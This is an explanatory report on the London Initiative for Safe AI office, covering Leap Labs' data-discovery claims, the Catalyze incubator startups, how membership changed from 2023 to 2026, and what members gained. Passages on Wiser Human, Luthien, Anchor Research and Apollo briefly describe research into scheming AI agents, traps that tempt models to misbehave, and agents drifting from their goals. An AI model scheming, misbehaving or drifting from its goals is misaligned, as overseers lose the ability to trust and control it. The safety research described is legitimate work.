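Leap's best-described case comes from plant biology. Researchers at IPSiM, a plant science institute in Montpellier, had data on plants' genes, nutrients and roots. In a 2025 startup pitch on the AI Conference website, Leap said its system had found a new combination of genotype and nutrients that "dramatically improves root structures". Such an effect is difficult to find because the genotype and the nutrients might each look unimportant alone.

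All the speed claims come from Leap itself. According to the company's white paper, the IPSiM researchers would typically have spent months scrolling through Excel to make sense of such data, and the system found the relationships in under an hour. In the pitch, Leap claimed a general speedup of 100 times. *The Discovery Engine* (2025), the company's July paper, raised this to "hundreds of times faster than manual analysis" and said the system needs only hundreds of samples.

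The Excel comparison surprised a reader from ecology, because ecologists were already using statistical software and machine learning ten years earlier. Scrolling through a spreadsheet is a weak baseline. The hour also covers only the search for patterns, and a biologist would still have to grow more plants to confirm one.

Another reader doubted whether such findings reveal causes. They would do so only if the explanation described the network correctly and the network described the real process correctly, and the reader thought both assumptions were probably false. A network can predict well from something that merely accompanies the cause. The reader suggested testing the system on artificial data with known causes, and adding fake variables that correlate with the outcome but can't influence it, to see whether the system reports them as important. The word "improves" would be easier to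 defend if the IPSiM researchers had assigned the nutrients in a controlled experiment than if they had observed plants in the wild.

In the pitch, Leap also claimed to have strong evidence against a basic assumption in meteorology, to have 11 scientific collaborations, and to be in talks about a first industrial pilot. It planned to sell first to agricultural biotechnology and materials companies.

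### What Leap does now

By 2026, Leap was offering the system as Disco. Customers can run it from Python, and AI agents can use it through a remote server, according to Leap Laboratories' *Disco*. Leap has therefore kept its 2023 plan to sell access over the internet, but customers now supply a dataset for the system to learn from instead of a model for it to explain.

Leap Labs has also added some statistical checks. Disco tests each pattern on data held back from the search. It adjusts for the number of patterns it tried, because a search through thousands of combinations will find some that look impressive by luck. It then compares the remaining patterns with published research to judge whether they are new. These checks are an improvement, and partly resolve readers' earlier questions about how Leap separated real patterns from chance. They don't address the objection about causes, because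 a misleading correlation can appear just as reliably in the held-back data.

Rumbelow still writes about language models. In a 2026 post on how researchers find features in them, Rumbelow accepted that sparse autoencoders work and can find millions of features in very large models, but criticised them for combining two separate commitments in one training objective, one of which is to reconstruct the model's activity accurately. Artificial tests by Korznikov and colleagues, in which good reconstructions often missed the true features, give some support to that criticism. The post is closer to Leap's original purpose than anything in Disco's product description.

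### The Catalyze startups

Leap was already a company when it arrived at LISA, but other founders came to the office to start one. Catalyze Impact, an incubator for AI safety organisations, ran a pilot programme for eleven organisations in London in the winter of 2024/25 and thanked LISA's office staff for their help. Taking part did not make these organisations Organisation Members of LISA, and only four gave London as a base.

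| Problem | Organisation | Base | Funding sought in early 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keeping AI agents under control | Wiser Human | London | $400,000 |
| | Luthien | Seattle | $500,000 |
| | Anchor Research | United States | $50,000 to $200,000 |
| Automating safety research | Jacques Thibodeau's unnamed company | San Francisco Bay Area | $400,000 |
| | Lyra Research | San Francisco | $100,000 |
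| Finding new approaches to alignment | Live Theory | London | $100,000 to $500,000 |
| | Aintelope | Remote, registered in Germany | 475,000 (no currency given) |
| | Netholabs | London | Investment, no figure given |
| Securing AI hardware | TamperSec | Germany | Up to $2 million |
| Changing AI companies from within | More Light | London and San Francisco | About $700,000 |
| | AI Leadership Collective | San Francisco | $264,000 for six months |

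Most of these requests were for about as much as Leap had raised in grants, and were also meant to cover a few salaries and some computing.

TamperSec had the most concrete product. Its founder, Jonathan Happel, was developing a secure box that fits around existing servers. The box holds a secret key that proves the hardware is genuine, and deletes the key if it detects tampering, even at the scale of nanometres. Governments might one day agree to limit AI development and check compliance using chips that report their own activity, but such an agreement would fail if someone could open and alter a chip unnoticed. Happel had built two versions of the box by early 2025 and hoped to have one ready for sale that year.

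Wiser Human and Luthien both worked on AI control. Wiser Human's founders, Francesca Gomez and Sebastien Ben M'Barek, planned to work out how a scheming agent could cause serious harm, set traps to tempt models into misbehaving, and test which safeguards held. They also wanted to show the failures to executives responsible for risk. Luthien's founder, Jai Dhyani, had trained and deployed models at large technology companies and wanted to turn control research into software that other companies could install. The projects complement each other, since Luthien would need to know which safeguards fail. Anchor Research looked at a related problem. Most safety tests are short, so an agent that passes them might still drift from its goals after running for days or weeks.

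The two automation companies faced the same objection as Leap, that an AI system that can run safety experiments can run other experiments too. Partly for this reason and partly to protect the business, Thibodeau planned to keep some of the technology private and share it only with vetted researchers. Thibodeau also intended to use it later in other important areas of research, so the precaution depended on choosing those areas well. Ronak Mehta of Lyra Research thought delay was the greater danger, because AI companies were already automating their own work. Mehta expected AI to be able to do most existing research and engineering within six months, which was too optimistic.

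Aintelope planned to test whether mechanisms like fear and social bonding could make simulated agents behave safely. Live Theory wanted AI to adapt safety research to each new situation, because ideas such as deception are hard to define in a way that fits every case. Netholabs was recording the brains of freely moving mice as a step towards reproducing a whole brain in software. More Light offered legal and security help to people who report problems at AI companies, and the AI Leadership Collective planned a three-month fellowship for 25 employees who wanted to improve safety practices where they worked.

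Catalyze reported that several of the eleven had already received funding. Luthien had a seed grant, and TamperSec had several backers. It is unclear which were still active in late 2026. Several had a single founder and no settled legal structure when the programme ended, so some may well have since closed, merged or changed direction.

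## How the membership changed from 2023 to 2026

Many of LISA's first members were working side by side before the office opened in September 2023. In LISA's *Testimonials Individual Researchers*, Hoagy Cunningham, lead author of the 2023 sparse autoencoder paper, recalled joining "the previous version of LISA" in about April 2023. It was then a workspace in Moorgate, in the City of London, for researchers on the MATS extension. ARENA ran its second course in the same offices. BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, also started in Moorgate. In an early job advertisement, Apollo Research said it shared a building with the "London AI safety hub (ex SERI MATS office)".

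Funding for LISA's forerunner came through Conjecture, a London AI company. Open Philanthropy paid Conjecture to provide office space and operations support for a MATS group that had started in Berkeley, and gave it $223,569 for ARENA. In April 2023, Open Philanthropy gave Conjecture a further $245,000 for the London extension of the third MATS cohort, according to *Conjecture — SERI MATS (2023)*. So both programmes in LISA's launch announcement had funding and a place to work before LISA did.

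This strengthens LISA's claim to some of the 2023 papers, a claim that looked weak given the opening date. Cunningham worked in Moorgate while developing the sparse autoencoder research. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who mentored Arthur Conmy and Callum McDougall, wrote in LISA's *Testimonials Visiting Researchers* that both used LISA as their office during MATS, when they worked on *Copy Suppression*. If the Moorgate workspace counts as LISA, at least these two papers are connected to it.

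LISA then moved twice, from Moorgate to Whitechapel and then to Shoreditch, as BlueDot Impact's *BlueDot Leaving Party* confirms. Its registered office was a Techspace building on Commercial Road, Whitechapel, until 27 March 2024, according to Endole. In early 2024, Fox and colleagues told a reader that the office would probably move to the Old Street and Shoreditch area within months. They wanted more room, and the area is close to the technology companies around King's Cross and to trains for Oxford and Cambridge. By early 2025 LISA was advertising jobs at Old Street, and the Charity Commission gives its address as 25 Holywell Row, Shoreditch.

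### Who was at the office

There is no known complete list of members, and the charity register names LISA's trustees but not its tenants. The best substitutes are the examples in LISA's launch post, chief executive advertisement and strategy page, and in two LASR Labs recruitment notices for its research programme at the office.

| Date | Source | Organisations | Programmes | Individuals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
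| Early 2024 | Fox and colleagues | Apollo Research, Leap Labs, BlueDot Impact | MATS extension, ARENA | Independent researchers, and people from ten named outside bodies "amongst others" |
| Early 2025 | LISA, job advertisement | Apollo Research, BlueDot Impact | ARENA, MATS extension, Pivotal, LASR Labs, PIBBSS, Catalyze Impact | People from more than 50 other bodies |
| April 2025 (stored copy) | LISA, strategy page | Apollo Research, Leap Labs, BlueDot Impact | LASR Labs, MATS, ARENA, PIBBSS, Pivotal | "Many", with no count |
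| For applications due 30 March 2026 | LASR Labs | Apollo Research, BlueDot Impact | LASR Labs, ARENA, Pivotal | No separate mention |
| For applications due 20 September 2026 | LASR Labs | Apollo Research, IAPS, Tarbell | LASR Labs, ARENA, Pivotal | No separate mention |

The named organisations and programmes do quite different things:

| Body | What it does |
| --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Tests AI models for scheming and builds tools to monitor AI agents |
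| Leap Labs | Uses interpretability to find patterns in scientific data |
| BlueDot Impact | Trains people in AI safety and biosecurity |
| IAPS (Institute for AI Policy and Strategy) | Nonpartisan think tank on AI policy |
| Tarbell | Supports journalists who cover AI |
| MATS extension | Lets people who have finished MATS continue their research |
| ARENA | Teaches machine-learning engineering for safety research |
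| LASR Labs | Puts people in teams of three or four to write a technical paper in 13 weeks |
| Pivotal | Runs a research fellowship with mentors |
| PIBBSS | Brings researchers from other sciences into AI safety |
| Catalyze Impact | Helps founders start AI safety organisations |

These lists show who was a member more reliably than who wasn't. Each gives only examples, introduced by "such as" or "e.g.", so a missing name may mean only that the writer preferred others. LASR Labs was also writing for applicants, who would be more impressed by a well-known research group than by a three-person startup. A listed organisation may also have left since the page was last updated.

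The count of 50 bodies in 2025 has a similar problem. The ten in the launch post were only a selection, so the number did not necessarily grow fivefold. The count also covers affiliations, not people, so it could mean 50 researchers with one desk each or a larger number who visit occasionally.

### Leap Labs, BlueDot and Apollo

Leap Labs is the hardest of the three to place. LISA left it out of the early 2025 advertisement but still named it on the strategy page archived that April. Part of that page repeats the launch post almost word for word, with the same three organisations in the same order, so Leap's name could be left over from 2024. But someone had revised the page's summary to add Pivotal and had kept Leap in it.

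Leap had probably stopped using LISA as its main base by early 2026, but it could have left a year earlier or kept a desk or two. CorpSignals' *Leap Laboratories Ltd* shows that Leap's British company moved its registered office from Leonard Street, near LISA, to a flat in north-west London on 30 January 2026. This is weak evidence that Leap left LISA that month, because Leonard Street was not LISA's address and a registered office, where a company receives official post, need not be where anyone works. The company was still active, with three employees and about £27,000 in current assets. Speedinvest's *Leap Labs*, an investor's undated page, lists Mile End, Kingston Vale and California among Leap's locations, which look more like places where staff live than offices.

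BlueDot Impact's departure is much clearer, because it held a leaving party at Holywell Row. It told guests that it was opening a San Francisco office and that most of its staff were moving there, after three years at LISA. The invitation is undated, but BlueDot's job advertisement *Head of Operations* puts the expansion in the first quarter of 2026. LASR Labs still named BlueDot in the notice for March applicants but dropped it from the one for September. Most of the team therefore probably left in the first half of 2026 or soon after. A few people may have stayed in London, and LISA's 2026 events calendar lists BlueDot as a co-host of hackathons.

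BlueDot had become larger and better funded than the organisations LISA was set up for. It had doubled from four people to eight in four months and planned to reach at least 25 within a year. It could also afford its own office, having raised $25 million in 2025, about seven times the total of the four known grants that LISA had received from its main funder.

Apollo Research most likely stayed. It said in a 2025 job advertisement, *Evals Research Scientist / Engineer*, that it shared its London building with LISA. This may mean that Apollo has its own rooms and lease, though LISA called it a resident organisation in the same year. LASR Labs still named Apollo for the September 2026 deadline.

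But Apollo has changed a lot since it arrived. It started as a project under the legal umbrella of another charity, Rethink Priorities. In January 2026, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a company that can make a profit but has a stated public purpose, and that it would have a separate team to build products. By May it had a San Francisco office and was hiring for all its technical roles there and in London, according to Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026*. In a later advertisement, Apollo Research gave the workplace as its "London or San Francisco office" and did not mention LISA in the location description.

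The founders argued for London on the grounds that many good people can't or won't move to the Bay Area. That may still be true of individuals, but two of the three organisations they named at launch have now opened offices there, and one has moved most of its staff. If this continues, organisations will start at LISA and leave, or partly leave, once they have money. That is a reasonable outcome for an office meant to support small organisations, although LISA has to keep finding new ones.

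IAPS and Tarbell may be the replacements. Neither appears in the earlier lists, so they probably joined LISA, or at least became more prominent there, in 2025 or 2026. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS)* places the institute in San Francisco, so it may have only a few London staff at LISA. The two also make the list of organisations less technical. In early 2024 it had two research companies and a course provider, and by late 2026 it had a research company, a policy think tank and a journalism organisation.

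### The growth in programmes

LISA named two programmes at launch and six a year later. Catalyze Impact was certainly a later addition, because it held its first incubator in the winter of 2024/25. It is less certain that LASR Labs and PIBBSS were, because they appear in the body of the launch post on LessWrong but not in the copy on the Effective Altruism Forum. Someone may have added them to the LessWrong version later, or they may already have been using the office when LISA opened.

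The desks can serve several programmes in a year, because the six programmes need not all be in the building at once. ARENA lasts four to five weeks, according to Fox, and Pivotal lasts nine. LASR Labs planned one group for 20 July to 16 October 2026 and the next for 11 January to 9 April 2027, leaving a gap of almost three months.

At LASR Labs, one such group, participants spend a week assessing possible projects, then twelve weeks writing and submitting a paper with a supervisor. LASR Labs reports that it had three papers at the main NeurIPS conference in 2025, one of them chosen for a talk, and that 90% of its alumni work in AI safety or security. Its selection process and supervisors presumably contributed more to these results than the office space did. In 2026 it raised the living allowance from £11,000 to £15,000.

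There is direct evidence of LASR Labs, ARENA, Pivotal and the PIBBSS and Iliad residency at the office in 2026. The MATS extension is missing from both LASR notices, but they leave out so many names that it may well still be there. The number of programmes clearly rose between 2023 and 2025, but there is no good evidence that it has risen since.

### What members said they gained

LISA collected testimonials from five organisations and programmes. The most useful ones describe particular events:

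- Jessica Rumbelow of Leap Labs first met the company's first full-time research hire, an ARENA graduate, in the office.
- Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo reported several research collaborations with people at LISA, as well as time saved on food and equipment.
- Will Saunter of BlueDot found extra teaching staff there at the last minute for workshops with the British government.
- Henry Sleight of MATS wrote that one researcher took a job at a member organisation and that several others joined projects with people they had not worked closely with before.
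- Callum McDougall of ARENA named Apollo, Leap Labs, Conjecture and an OpenAI team among the places where participants had gone to work.

The hiring claims are plausible, and one case has outside support. Rusheb Shah took ARENA in the Moorgate office and was at Apollo Research by the time of the testimonials. Apollo says Shah now leads its infrastructure and security team. Shah credited the course with a "huge amount of value" but did not say that being in the same office led to the job.

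Cunningham gave the fullest account of how the office might have changed someone's work. Before April 2023, Cunningham was an independent researcher on a first grant, working in the British Library and hardly speaking to anyone. Conversations in Moorgate about superposition gave Cunningham an idea. Cunningham emailed another researcher about it and through them reached Lee Sharkey, who had made progress in the same direction but lacked time to continue. Sharkey became Cunningham's mentor at MATS. The sparse autoencoder paper came out of that summer, and a job offer from Anthropic followed. Cunningham guessed that without the office there would have been a 50% chance of getting into MATS and "probably a much lower quality of output".

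Other individuals estimated how they would have fared without LISA. Sohaib Imran of Lancaster University estimated that working there increased productivity by nearly 50%, mostly because being around colleagues made it easier to put in the hours. An anonymous MATS researcher found LISA much better than working at home and better than another shared office in London, but complained that high fees kept many people away.

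LISA published these accounts while seeking money, and four of the five people who wrote for organisations and programmes (Hobbhahn, Sleight, McDougall and Rumbelow) sat on its advisory board. They knew the office well, but they had helped to found it. Even the complaint about fees could help LISA appeal to donors, since more donations would allow lower fees. People who tried LISA and found it distracting, or left because it cost too much, had little reason to send a testimonial.

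There was also no comparison group. Cunningham and Imran compared their own lives before and after, but other things were changing too, such as Cunningham gaining experience and soon having a mentor. The specific events are more convincing than the percentages, because Leap did hire someone and BlueDot did find its teachers, but both might have done so through ARENA's alumni or their own contacts. The datable accounts are from around the end of 2023, when LISA had been open for a few months, so they are little evidence about the larger office in Shoreditch.

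### Leaving for companies and government

Within months of LISA's opening, Fox and colleagues reported that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the British government's AI Safety Institute and several universities had hired LISA Residents. They did not say how many. One of their aims was for former members to hold "key positions" across industry, academia and government within two years.

They had good reason to count these hires as successes. A researcher living on short grants gets a stable income and far more computing power, and may influence how a leading company builds its models. Cunningham's case is the best example, because the work on sparse autoencoders moved to Anthropic too. By Cunningham's account, sparse autoencoders had become a core interest of Anthropic's interpretability team, so that research gained staff from the move.

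But researchers who leave an agenda that companies ignore to take a company job will probably have to work on something else. The loss to the agenda may be larger than the number of departures suggests, since employers tend to pick the strongest people and a neglected agenda may have only a handful of researchers to begin with. An office that makes those researchers easier to hire could therefore do the agenda some harm.

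Some of those who leave come back to help. McDougall, who received an offer from Anthropic while working at LISA, now works at Google DeepMind and is on LASR Labs' list of current and recent supervisors, along with people from Apollo and the government institute. The founders had hoped for this kind of mentoring. It gives newcomers better supervision than they would get from one another, but it may also steer them towards subjects that large employers already care about, which does little for the neglected agendas. LISA has given no figures on what departing Residents had been working on or whether anyone continued that work, which one would need to know to judge the balance.
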